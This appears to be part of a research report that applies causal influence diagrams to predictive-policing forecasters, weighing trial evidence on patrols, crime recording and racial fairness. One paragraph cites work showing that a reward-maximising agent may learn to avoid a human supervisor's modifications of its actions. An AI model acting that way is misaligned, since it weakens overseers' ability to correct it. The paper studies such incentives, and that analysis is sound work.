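$$U_{\text{log}} = -\ell(F_1, H) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{live}} = -\ell(F_1, R_1)$$

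$H$ stands for held-out records, which are past records that developers keep out of the training data to test the model. In the figures below, angle brackets mark the utility. For legibility, the figures leave out $N$, which influences $L_0$, $H$ and $C_1$, and the direct arrow from $P_1$ to $R_1$.

Scored on the log:

```
H -----------------> <U>
                      ^
                      |
L0 ---> [F1] ---------+
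         |
         +---> P1 ---> C1 ---> R1 ---> L1
```

Scored live:

```
L0 ---> [F1] ----------------------------> <U>
         |                                  ^
         |                                  |
         +---> P1 ---> C1 ---> R1 ----------+
```

In the first figure, patrols and crime are on a branch that never reaches the utility. Mohler and colleagues' test in Indianapolis had this form, with 2012 records as $L_0$ and 2013 records as $H$. If developers instead score the model on the records it was trained on, $L_0$ replaces $H$. Creager and colleagues note that a similar diagram needs only a small change to switch to held-out data. In the pipeline, this choice doesn't affect the main point, since the forecast can't alter either set of records.

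In the second figure, the forecast affects the utility directly, because the loss compares it with the records, and indirectly, because it changes the records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses a simpler diagram, with an arrow directly from a prediction to the outcome it is about. According to the paper, this arrow separates the problem from ordinary supervised learning. In the crime pipeline, the forecast influences the records through patrols.

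In the two-round diagram, each forecast has its own utility node because each day's training run minimises its own loss. When the second forecast is scored on the log, its utility depends on $F_2$ and on records in $L_1$, which $F_2$ can't change. Using the total score from several rounds as the first forecast's utility would define a different objective and require different arrows.

A loss can also mention patrols and still be scored on the log. To make patrols fairer, Mohler and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood. It is proportional to

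$$\sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

where $p_m$ is the amount of patrol that racial group $m$ receives per person. However, they calculate $p_m$ from the boxes that the model would have flagged on each day of the training window, and they assume that every flagged box gets the same amount of patrol. No actual patrol enters the calculation, so this utility depends only on the model's output, past records and census figures.

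Neither version of the diagram has a direct arrow from true crime to the utility, although a city presumably cares about true crime. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes building influence diagrams from what someone values. Each variable that matters in itself gets a value node, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects. The diagram for a city council that cares about crime would have a value node with arrows from true crime and recorded crime. A forecaster's utility is instead whatever number the training or selection procedure computes from police data, so a live score depends on true crime only through the records.

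Which figure applies depends on the learning algorithm as well as on how the city works. An influence diagram represents what the algorithm optimises, which can differ from the process that produced its data. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents that learn from rewards while something, such as a human supervisor, changes some of their actions. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest total reward takes these changes into account and may learn to avoid them. In the same environment, Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nothing changed its actions, so the two algorithms need different diagrams.

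Similarly, two crime forecasters could send patrols to the same streets and add the same records to the log, even though only one has a utility that depends on those records.

### Two cells with numbers

The arrows don't give the size or direction of any effect, so it helps to have an example with invented numbers. Take two boxes on the map, called cells, each with at most one crime per period. Let $p$ be 1 if police patrol a cell and 0 if they don't. A crime occurs with probability $c(p)$, and if it occurs it enters the log with probability $q(p)$. The recorded rate is then

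$$r(p) = c(p)\, q(p)$$

The main problem in cell 1 is something like burglary. Victims report half the offences, and a visible patrol deters most offenders. The main problem in cell 2 is something like drug dealing, which hardly anyone reports. Patrols there barely reduce the number of offences, but officers see most of them.

| | Chance of a crime, $c$ | Chance that it is recorded, $q$ | Recorded rate, $r$ |
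|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, no patrol | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cell 1, patrol | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Cell 2, no patrol | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Cell 2, patrol | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Without patrols the two cells have the same amount of crime, but the log contains five times as many records from cell 1. Patrols reduce true crime in both cells. They also reduce recorded crime in cell 1, but increase it about sevenfold in cell 2.

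The difference comes from the two arrows that leave the patrols. In cell 1, the recorded rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 if patrols changed only the amount of crime, and would rise to 0.54 if they changed only the recording. The deterrent effect is stronger, so the two effects together lower the rate to 0.18. In cell 2, the deterrent effect alone would lower the rate from 0.06 to 0.055 and the recording effect alone would raise it to 0.48, so the recording effect is stronger.

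Police patrol a cell if its forecast is at least 0.25. This rule is simpler than the top-20 list in Los Angeles, where a box's place depended on the forecasts for all the other boxes, and it lets us analyze each cell separately. Forecasts move in steps of 0.01, so 0.24 is the highest forecast that doesn't lead to a patrol. We use steps partly for convenience and partly because Everitt and colleagues define their models for variables with finitely many values. The example also keeps $N$ constant and assumes a log long enough for chance variation to average out.

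In both cells, the threshold of 0.25 lies between the recorded rates with and without patrols. Suppose police have never patrolled either cell. Cell 1's past records then have a rate of 0.30, so a forecast of 0.30 is exactly right when scored on the log. But that forecast triggers a patrol, which lowers the recorded rate to 0.18, so the forecast is 0.12 too high when scored live. In cell 2, the forecast that matches past records is 0.06. This doesn't trigger a patrol, so the recorded rate stays at 0.06 and the forecast is right whether it is scored on the log or live.

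## How well is each arrow in the diagram supported by evidence?

Each arrow is a claim about what happens in a real city, and the forecaster can affect crime or the records only if several of these claims hold at once. Suppose police patrol a box with probability $a_1$ when the forecaster lists it and $a_0$ when it doesn't. In the notation of the two-cell example, listing the box changes its recorded rate by

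$$(a_1 - a_0)\,\big(r(1) - r(0)\big)$$

The first bracket is the strength of the arrow from forecast to patrols. The second combines the effects of patrols on crime and on recording. If either bracket is close to zero, the forecaster can hardly change the records. The diagram would still admit a control incentive under live scoring, because even a weak effect is drawn as an arrow, but the forecaster could gain very little score.

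### Do officers go where the forecast points?

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, apparently didn't follow the forecasts they received. PredPol gave them 23,760 forecasts between February and December 2018, and officers reported visiting 129 of the locations, about one in 180, according to *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the US news site The Markup. City officials said that they never used the software to direct patrols, and that the 129 visits were cars that happened to pass through the forecast areas. If so, $a_1$ equals $a_0$ and the arrow is missing. PredPol's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol these areas, but the patrol data fit the officials' account better. Plainfield may not be typical. The Markup asked 38 police departments for patrol data, and no other department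 supplied more than a day's worth.

The article's main finding is that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. This count leaves out the visited boxes. Most of these forecasts were bound to miss, because the software made about 80 a day for a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. Comparing boxes chosen in different ways is more informative. Mohler and colleagues did this in Kent, where officers never received the forecasts, and in Los Angeles on days when officers had the other map. The algorithm's boxes captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as a human analyst's boxes.

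The police in Plainfield weren't following any model's forecasts, so the arrow from forecasts to policing was missing there. If the vendor had compared several models by their live hit rates in Plainfield, no model could have raised its score by changing where the police went.

Police managers often don't know whether officers follow the forecasts. In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese (2021) describe three years of field research with police in Germany and Switzerland, where several forces used PRECOBS, a program that predicts repeat burglaries. An analyst imports new burglary reports, dismisses implausible alerts and sends the rest to local stations with a map. After that, managers have to trust their officers, because police unions oppose GPS tracking of patrols and data protection law restricts it. One interviewee complained of colleagues who put the handout in their back pocket and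 forgot about it. Nearly all the patrol officers said they visited risk areas when they could, but that emergency calls took priority.

Officers might also have gone to the same places without a forecast, which would make $a_0$ high. They hear about recent burglaries at the start of a shift, and a senior officer told Egbert and Leese that officers might already be watching those streets by intuition. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a master's thesis quoted by The Markup that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

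The best evidence for this arrow comes from an experiment in Pittsburgh. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones into two halves and alternated between them every week for a year. They used models to pick hot spots in both halves, but gave officers only the hot spots in that week's half. Officers made 12.9 proactive patrols a week in each hot spot they were given, and 1.9 in each hot spot the researchers withheld.

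The Pittsburgh police set a target of 45 minutes of patrol per hot spot per day, and officers delivered 35.5. A forecast probably affects where officers patrol much more when managers attach a target like this than when they only hand out a map.

### Do patrols reduce crime?

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) separated the effect of patrols from the tendency of police to go where crime is already high. The data came from an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police used PredPol. Until 20 November 2019, the software ranked boxes for the day shift by car burglaries, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about shots fired. The police then added residential and commercial burglary, which changed the list of 24 boxes that officers received for each district. The software kept computing the old list, but officers no longer saw it.

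Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list at times when officers had that list with boxes on it at times when they didn't. Jabri adjusts for whether each box was also on the new list, its usual level of crime and its recent crimes, and assumes that no other change in November 2019 affected these boxes differently. A police official told Jabri that the timing of the change was random.

When officers had the list, there were 2.9 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a drop of about 30 percent relative to the average of 9.3 for listed boxes. However, the standard error is 1.5, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of nearly six. Jabri also compared boxes that just made the list with boxes that just missed it. This gave a larger drop of 5.0, but Jabri had to reconstruct the software's risk scores with a neural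 network and discard the boxes that the network misclassified.

Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the estimate combines two arrows, from the list to patrols and from patrols to crime. This is helpful for studying the forecaster's incentives, because the forecaster controls only the list. The effect is small in absolute terms. With 24 boxes per district, it amounts to about one fewer crime per district every fourteen day shifts.

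All these studies count recorded crimes, so they estimate the change in $r(p)$, whereas the arrow is about the change in $c(p)$. For burglary and car theft, this probably doesn't matter much. Victims make most of the reports, and if a patrol affects the chance that a crime is recorded, it most likely increases that chance. In that case, a 30 percent fall in recorded crime means true crime fell by at least 30 percent. The studies would overestimate the fall in crime if the presence of police made residents less willing to call them. The Markup mentions a study in New York in which more use of force by police led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems.

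On each of the 510 days covered by the Los Angeles trials, patrols were randomly assigned either the algorithm's map or the analyst's. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols with the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent "as a function of patrol time", which means 7.4 percent per thousand minutes of patrol, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's online summary of evaluations. With the analyst's map, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

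The draw didn't determine how many minutes officers spent in the boxes. On a busy day, officers have less spare time and there is often more crime, so crime could be lower on days with more patrol time even if patrols had no effect. The same bias should have affected days with the analyst's map, but the association was much weaker on those days, so the bias is probably not the whole explanation.

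In Pittsburgh, treated hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes over the year than control hot spots, a 25 percent reduction from a base of about 95. The effect came entirely from foot patrols. Car patrols, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues expected to last about five minutes each, made no measurable difference. Officers chose whether to walk or drive, so this contrast is weaker evidence than the overall result.

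Marked cars did better in Philadelphia. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups:

- Officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call and went there when they had time.
- In addition, a marked police car patrolled only those areas for eight hours a day.
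- In addition, an unmarked car did the same.
- Officers had no access to the forecasts and worked as usual.

Property crime was 31 percent lower than expected with a marked car, and neither of the other treatments meaningfully reduced it. But as Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop, the 31 percent represented three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes, so the drop could well be due to chance. The roll-call result is more relevant to most forecasting systems, since many forces used PredPol in much the same way. It suggests that the arrow from forecast to patrols, the one from patrols to crime, or both can be very weak in ordinary use, though a trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

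Other trials also give mixed results. At the same workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were randomised field trials, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. One of the six was about traffic accidents. The other 155 studies tested algorithms on past data, so they provide a lot of evidence about accuracy on the log but almost none about the effect of patrols.

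*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports that more rigorous tests have more modest findings. When police in Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in those zones and rose in the rest of the city. The zones were not assigned at random, so they may have differed from the rest of the city in other ways. RAND's randomised trial of a forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

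Evaluations in three German states couldn't demonstrate an effect either. Burglary in Germany and Switzerland fell after about 2014, including in places that didn't use the software, so it is hard to credit the forecasts with the decline. Egbert and Leese do report one accidental experiment. In the autumn of 2015, a city reassigned the extra officers who usually responded to PRECOBS alerts, because it needed them to help with refugee arrivals. The software kept producing alerts, and a senior officer said that the predicted repeat burglaries all happened. Egbert and Leese point out that this evidence is anecdotal at best, but it is what we would expect if patrols had been preventing burglaries.

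Some patrols probably deter crime, but the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to depend on how long officers stay and whether people can see them.

### Does crime move elsewhere?

The evidence suggests that patrols do not push crime into nearby streets. If they did, the diagram would need an arrow from patrols in one box to crime in another, and total crime might not fall at all. When Jabri included the eight boxes around each listed box, the reduction grew from 2.9 to 4.8 crimes per 1,000. In Pittsburgh, cells next to treated hot spots had 8.6 percent fewer serious violent crimes, although the corresponding regression estimate was only weakly significant. The Los Angeles trials measured crime across whole police divisions, so a crime that moved a few streets away would still have counted.

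Crime could also move to another time of day. There was no sign of this in Philadelphia, where property crime was 40 percent lower than expected in the eight hours after the marked car left, but the counts were again tiny. None of these results rules out displacement over longer distances or to other types of crime.

### Do patrols change what enters the log?

Jabri's comparison gives some direct evidence that patrols add records of discovered offences. When officers had the list, traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 1.7 for listed boxes, but the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Calls about shots fired rose by about 0.6, compared with an average of 0.5, and this estimate was significant at the 5 percent level. Officers may have heard the shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby.

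The rise in shots-fired calls matters more for feedback, because PredPol used those calls as an input in this jurisdiction and did not use traffic incidents. The list therefore lowered some of the forecaster's inputs and raised another, much like the two invented cells. The drop in serious crime was about five times as large as the rise in shots-fired calls, so listing a box probably reduced its total records. Listing a box would be more likely to increase the number of records if the forecaster were trained mainly on offences that officers discover.

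What officers do in a box also affects how much they discover. Some German and Swiss officers told Egbert and Leese that they drove more slowly in risk areas, wound down the window to listen and paid more attention to small details. Several also said foreign number plates were a reason for a check. Under police policy in Pittsburgh, officers were to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests. The Markup asked the 37 other departments in its earlier investigation whether any arrest had resulted directly from a PredPol forecast, and none could name one.

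If a force trained its forecaster on arrests, patrols could also change the log differently for different racial groups. Jabri found that the list reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime but had no clear effect on arrests of Black people. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose, and arrests of white people in those incidents didn't change significantly.

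The Markup cites a 2012 Bureau of Justice Statistics report in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income victims. The forecast doesn't cause such differences, so they don't give the forecaster another way to influence its score, but they do affect how much deterrence changes the records. For example, preventing ten burglaries means eight fewer records in an area where residents report 80 percent of burglaries, but four fewer where they report 40 percent.

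### Do new records change the next forecast?

The arrow from crime records to later forecasts is the best documented, because developers built it into the software. PredPol refit its model daily. HunchLab's inputs included crime counts over six periods of 28 to 364 days, and crimes from the past 3, 7 and 14 days. In Pittsburgh, the model for long-term hot spots was each cell's average over the past 12 months. The model for temporary hot spots was a neural network that used a moving two-year window. If a model takes new records as input, they can change its forecasts even when nobody refits its parameters.

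The arrow is strong, but patrols may change a box's records only slightly. In Jabri's data, 1,924 boxes were on the old list at least once over about nine months, and 83 percent of them were on it for 30 day shifts or fewer. At 2.9 crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, 30 listings would remove about 0.09 of a crime from a box's records. This would barely affect a rate that the software estimates from a year of data. The records would change more for boxes that stay on the list for months and for boxes where officers discover many of the offences.

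HunchLab also used inputs that patrols don't affect, such as the locations of schools, bus stops and hospitals, and data on household income and housing. The more a forecast depends on such inputs, the less yesterday's patrols can affect it.

### Which systems are still in use?

The two commercial products with the best field evidence no longer exist under their original names. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021, and The Markup reported in 2023 that the company would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, Resource Router. SoundThinking said it didn't buy Geolitica's code for predicting crime. It had bought the other product, HunchLab, in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions.

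Even before it closed, Geolitica was selling a version without forecasts. The police in San Ramon, California, chose the cheapest of three subscriptions, which didn't include automatic guidance on where to patrol. The diagram for such a customer has no arrow from forecast to patrols.

Forecasting has continued. Several speakers at the 2024 National Academies workshop said that the term "predictive policing" was falling out of use, and former police chief Jim Bueermann suggested that similar tools could become part of larger software systems that rely increasingly on AI. The chapter on place-based forecasting in the 2025 proceedings doesn't name current products or say how often their developers retrain them. PredPol's daily refit is well documented, but the systems that police use in 2026 may work differently.

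The table rates the evidence for each arrow.

| Arrow | Sign | Strength of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast → patrols | More patrols in listed boxes | Strong in Pittsburgh, weak or absent elsewhere | Officers may ignore the list, or would have gone there anyway |
| Patrols → true crime | Less property and violent crime | Moderate | Few crimes per box, and studies count only recorded crime |
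| Patrols → true crime in nearby boxes | Slightly less, if anything | Weak | Studies don't cover longer distances |
| Patrols → recorded crime, by discovery | More records of offences that officers find | Weak to moderate | Direct estimates come from one draft paper, and tactics vary |
| True crime → recorded crime | More records | Strong | Reporting differs by offence and group, and may change with police presence |
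| Recorded crime → next forecast | Higher forecast | Strong for PredPol and HunchLab | Little is known about how current products retrain |

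## Does a forecaster trained on past records have any incentive over crime?

A forecaster that developers train and test only on past records has no incentive to influence future crime, even if its forecasts strongly affect patrols and patrols strongly affect crime. But it can have an incentive to respond to past crime and past patrols, which may make its forecasts unfair. Both results follow from the graphical tests once the diagram shows where the records came from.

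So far, a single arrow from the lasting crime rate $N$ to the log $L_0$ has represented everything that happened before the first forecast. The figure below replaces that arrow with true crime $C_0$ and patrols $P_0$ during the training period. It also adds true crime $C_H$ during the held-out period and the neighbourhood's racial make-up $A$, which for now influences only past patrols.

```
 A --> P0 -------+
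       |         |
       v         v
 N --> C0 -----> L0 ---> [F1] ---> P1 ---> C1 ---> R1
 |                        |
 |                        v
 +---> CH -----> H ----> <U>
```

The figure omits the arrows from $N$ to $C_1$ and from $P_1$ to $R_1$, which don't change any of the results.

### Next period's crime

Two directed paths leave the forecast:

$$F_1 \to U \qquad\qquad F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1$$

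The forecaster can have a control incentive on next period's crime only if a path runs from $F_1$ through $C_1$ to $U$. The forecast influences $C_1$, but no path leads from $C_1$ to $U$. The new records will enter later logs and influence later forecasts, but this forecast's score doesn't depend on them.

$C_1$ has no value of control for the same reason. Even if the forecaster could set next month's burglaries to any number, its score would stay the same. A response incentive would need a path from $C_1$ to $F_1$, and there is none because the forecast comes first. Value of information isn't defined for $C_1$ because $C_1$ is a descendant of the forecast.

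These tests are sound, so the result holds however many burglaries the patrols deter. But it depends on the diagram being correct, and especially on nobody using $R_1$ to choose or adjust the forecaster.

Cell 1 of the invented example shows what this means in numbers. Police have never patrolled it, so its held-out records have a rate of 0.30. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and what the records show (1 for a crime, 0 for none), the expected loss is

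$$(f - 0.30)^2 + 0.30 \times 0.70$$

| Forecast | Patrol? | Chance of a crime next period | Expected loss on held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | yes | 0.20 | 0.2100 |
| 0.24 | no | 0.60 | 0.2136 |

The optimal forecast is 0.30, which cuts the chance of a crime by two thirds. To check for a control incentive, we keep the forecast at 0.30 but set crime to the level it would have had under a forecast of 0.24. The held-out records don't change, so the loss is still 0.2100. The forecaster therefore has no control incentive over crime, and the fall in crime is a side effect.

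The lack of an incentive also means that the score doesn't favour the forecast that is better for the neighbourhood. If the held-out rate were 0.245, forecasts of 0.24 and 0.25 would have the same loss, but only 0.25 would trigger a patrol. A rounding rule in the software could then determine whether the chance of a crime is 0.60 or 0.20.

### Crime in the held-out period

Held-out crime affects the utility along the path $C_H \to H \to U$, so the diagram admits value of control for it. If no crime had occurred in the held-out period, a forecast of zero would have been perfect. But the forecaster has no control incentive on $C_H$, because that period ended before anyone used the forecast.

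The held-out records also have value of information. A forecaster with access to them would copy them, so developers have to keep them out of the training data for the test to be valid.

### Past crime and past patrols

The forecaster can respond to the past only through the log, so we first need to check that the log is a requisite observation. It is, because information can flow from it to the utility along this path:

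$$L_0 \leftarrow C_0 \leftarrow N \to C_H \to H \to U$$

Places with many old records tend to have a high lasting crime rate, and therefore many held-out records too, so the minimal reduction keeps the arrow from the log to the forecast. Past crime affects the forecast through $C_0 \to L_0 \to F_1$, and past patrols affect it through $P_0 \to L_0 \to F_1$ and $P_0 \to C_0 \to L_0 \to F_1$, so the diagram admits a response incentive on both past crime and past patrols.

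A police force buys the software because it responds to past crime. As the two cells show, it also responds to past patrols, which is less welcome. The table covers the case where the training and held-out periods had the same patrols, so the best forecast is the past recorded rate.

| | Best forecast | Patrol next period? | Chance of a crime next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, no past patrols | 0.30 | yes | 0.20 |
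| Cell 1, past patrols | 0.18 | no | 0.60 |
| Cell 2, no past patrols | 0.06 | no | 0.60 |
| Cell 2, past patrols | 0.44 | yes | 0.55 |

Past patrols now lead the police to leave cell 1 but stay in cell 2. The diagram shows that an optimal forecaster may respond to past patrols, but not in which direction.

### Why patrol history is informative

The forecaster in the diagram sees the log but not where the police went. Patrol history would help it, even though past patrols have no arrow to held-out crime or held-out records. Information can flow along this path:

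$$P_0 \to L_0 \leftarrow C_0 \leftarrow N \to C_H \to H \to U$$

The log is a collider on this path because both patrols and crime affect it. The forecaster conditions on the log, which opens the path. A box with many records could have had a lot of crime or a lot of police, and if we learn that it had few police, a lot of crime becomes more likely.

A second path, $P_0 \to C_0 \leftarrow N \to C_H \to H \to U$, represents deterrence. Past crime is the collider on this path. Nobody observes it directly, but knowing the log, which is one of its descendants, also opens the path. Patrol history would therefore be informative even for a crime like burglary, where officers discover few offences themselves. If a heavily patrolled box has few records, the patrols may have been holding crime down.

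Suppose two cells both have a recorded rate of 0.18 in the training period. Police patrolled cell 1 throughout that period but never patrolled the other cell, where the chance of a crime is 0.36 and residents report half of crimes. Police then patrol neither cell during the held-out period, so the recorded rate rises to 0.30 in cell 1 and stays at 0.18 in the other.

A forecaster given only the log cannot distinguish the two kinds of box. If they are equally common, its best forecast for both is 0.24, with an expected squared error of 0.1824. With the patrol history, it could forecast 0.30 and 0.18, and the expected squared error would fall to 0.1788. The value of information is the difference, 0.0036, or about 2 percent of the original error.

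This small gain in accuracy would make a large difference to crime. A forecast of 0.24 is just too low for cell 1 to get a patrol, but at 0.30 it gets one, and the patrol cuts the chance of a crime from 0.60 to 0.20. Developers who looked only at the score might decide that patrol data weren't worth collecting.

### Results for every variable

In this table, "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive.

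| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial make-up, $A$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lasting crime rate, $N$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Past patrols, $P_0$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Past crime, $C_0$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Log, $L_0$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Held-out crime, $C_H$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| Held-out records, $H$ | yes | no | yes | no |
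| Next patrols, crime and records, $P_1$, $C_1$, $R_1$ | not defined | no | no | no |

Past patrols have value of control because they affect the log, and a more informative log allows better forecasts. If the forecaster could choose past patrols, it would gain from a pattern that made the log track the lasting crime rate closely. It would gain from choosing the neighbourhood's racial make-up only insofar as this changed past patrols.

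If developers score the forecast on the records it was trained on, the arrow into $U$ comes from $L_0$ instead of $H$. The last two columns stay the same for future crime, and the response incentives on past crime and patrols remain. But patrol history no longer has value of information, because the known log now blocks every path from $P_0$ to the utility. A forecaster could get a perfect score by reproducing its training records, so patrol data can't improve the score.

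### Race and patrol history

If the racial make-up of a neighbourhood influenced past patrols, it can also affect the forecast, along the path $A \to P_0 \to L_0 \to F_1$. The diagram then admits a response incentive on race, even though race isn't one of the forecaster's inputs. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that if this incentive is present, every optimal forecaster is counterfactually unfair.

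*Counterfactual Fairness* gives the underlying definition. In the notation of the pipeline, a forecaster is fair if, for every log $l$, every forecast $f$ and any two racial make-ups $a$ and $a'$,

$$\Pr(F_{a'} = f \mid L_0 = l, A = a) = \Pr(F = f \mid L_0 = l, A = a)$$

Here $F$ is the actual forecast and $F_{a'}$ is the forecast after an intervention that changes the racial make-up to $a'$. To compute $F_{a'}$, we infer from the actual log which values of the noise terms could have produced it. We then change the racial make-up, keep the noise the same and recompute patrols, crime, the log and the forecast.

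In an example with two neighbourhoods that both work like cell 2, police have patrolled one for years because of its racial make-up and have never patrolled the other. The recorded rate and the best forecast are both 0.44 in the patrolled neighbourhood and 0.06 in the other. If the patrolled neighbourhood had the racial make-up of the other, it would have had no patrols, and its recorded rate and forecast would both have been 0.06. The forecast is therefore counterfactually unfair. True crime is slightly less likely in the patrolled neighbourhood, with a chance of 0.55 compared with 0.60 in the other.

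Unfair treatment can mean too little policing as well as too much. In neighbourhoods like cell 1, extra patrols sent because of race lower the recorded rate to 0.18, and the police then withdraw from residents whom the patrols were protecting from burglary.

Even with an arrow from race to patrols, the incentive may not exist in a real city. For example, there would be no incentive if race influenced patrols only very slightly and forecasts could change only in coarse steps. But where the incentive does exist, more data or better training can't remove the unfairness, because even the best possible forecaster for that score is unfair.

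#### Would a different definition of fairness clear the forecaster?

Carey and colleagues discuss the objection that counterfactual fairness is too strict. In their invented example, a model predicts car accidents from a driver's address. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Someone might argue that address is reasonable to use, so an effect of race through address is acceptable. Path-specific definitions of fairness count only effects along unfair paths.

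That defence is weaker for patrol history. In the crime diagram, race affects the records because police treated neighbourhoods differently, which is what critics call unfair. A police force could more plausibly defend a path from race through poverty to true crime, but the response incentive arises in the diagram even without such a path.

Carey and colleagues also mention a more lenient test, which finds an incentive for unfairness only if an attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The test finds no such incentive for race in the accident example, because the model already has the address and race would add nothing. It does find one in the crime diagram, because the forecaster isn't given past patrols and race is a clue to them, so race would help it interpret the log.

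Giving the forecaster the patrol history would block that path. If race influenced records only through patrols, it would then have no value of information, though the response incentive could remain. How much patrol data helps also depends on the held-out records. If police kept patrolling the same neighbourhood during the held-out period, its rate in those records is 0.44, and the best forecast is still 0.44 however much patrol data the forecaster has.

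#### Reproduced and introduced unfairness

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes disparities that a model introduces from those it copies from its data. It compares the difference in average outcome between two groups in the records the model tries to predict with the same difference in the model's predictions. If the difference is larger in the predictions, the model has introduced some of the disparity.

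In the example with two neighbourhoods like cell 2, both differences are $0.44 - 0.06 = 0.38$, so the forecaster adds no disparity relative to the held-out records. The disparity was already in the records, so comparing the forecasts with them wouldn't reveal it.

Dispatch then widens the disparity, since one neighbourhood gets a patrol and the other gets none. Ashurst and colleagues describe a similar jump in an invented hiring test, which 51 percent of maths graduates and 49 percent of statistics graduates pass. Maths graduates make up 80 percent of the male applicants and 20 percent of the female applicants, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" does best by passing every mathematician and failing every statistician, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points. A top-20 list also turns small differences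 in forecasts into all-or-nothing decisions, but this happens after the forecast, so a fairness check on the forecaster alone would miss this effect.

#### What would a fair forecaster need?

*Counterfactual Fairness* proves that a prediction is fair if it uses only variables that aren't descendants of the protected attribute. The forecaster's only input, the log, is a descendant of race in the diagram, so the forecaster would have to ignore the log to get this guarantee. Some of HunchLab's other inputs, such as the locations of bus stops, might not be descendants of race, though segregation may have influenced where a city put them.

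The paper's alternative is to estimate hidden factors, including differences in enforcement, and base predictions on those. This requires knowing how race changed the records. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) addresses the related problem of predicting arrests after a defendant's release, and finds no apparent way to soundly estimate what those arrests would be if race played no role in them. An analyst can often draw the arrow from race to patrols with some confidence but still be unable to work out what the log would have contained without that influence.

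### The effect on crime is still real

Police buy the forecaster to reduce crime, but it has no incentive over crime because its score doesn't include that aim. It is useful to them because held-out records and future crime share a cause, the lasting crime rate. A forecaster that predicts the records well will therefore tend to send patrols to places where crime is likely, so its side effect on crime is systematic.

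*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives an example of a foreseen side effect. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By the paper's definition, Bob intends an outcome of his action if some other action would be just as good for him once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't start a fire if he could get the money without one. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire for the money if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

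The same check works for cell 1. Suppose that a forecast of 0.24 were guaranteed to lower crime just as much as a forecast of 0.30. Its loss would still be higher, at 0.2136 compared with 0.2100 for the forecast of 0.30, so the fall in crime isn't a reason for choosing 0.30. This version of intent and Carey's both have the same graphical test as a control incentive, so the diagram rules out both.

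Alice still loses her car, and side effects of forecasts can also do harm. The diagram admits an impact incentive on next period's crime because that crime and the utility are both descendants of the forecast.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reports such a side effect in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the recommender's control incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it repeatedly showed people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive to influence a variable makes a system safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Crime probably isn't stable in this sense,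 since sending patrols to the wrong streets can leave other people unprotected.

A forecaster can also become less fair through its effect on decisions. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) simulates a model that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. At first, its predictions are equally reliable for two groups. Lenders then approve more loans for applicants in the disadvantaged group whom the model expected not to buy a home. Many of them do buy one, so the model's negative predictions become less reliable for that group. The extra loans help these applicants but make the model fail the fairness test it had passed. Likewise, the forecast of 0.30 for cell 1 is too high once patrols arrive. If one racial group mostly lives in places like cell 1, forecasts will overstate recorded crime mainly for that group.

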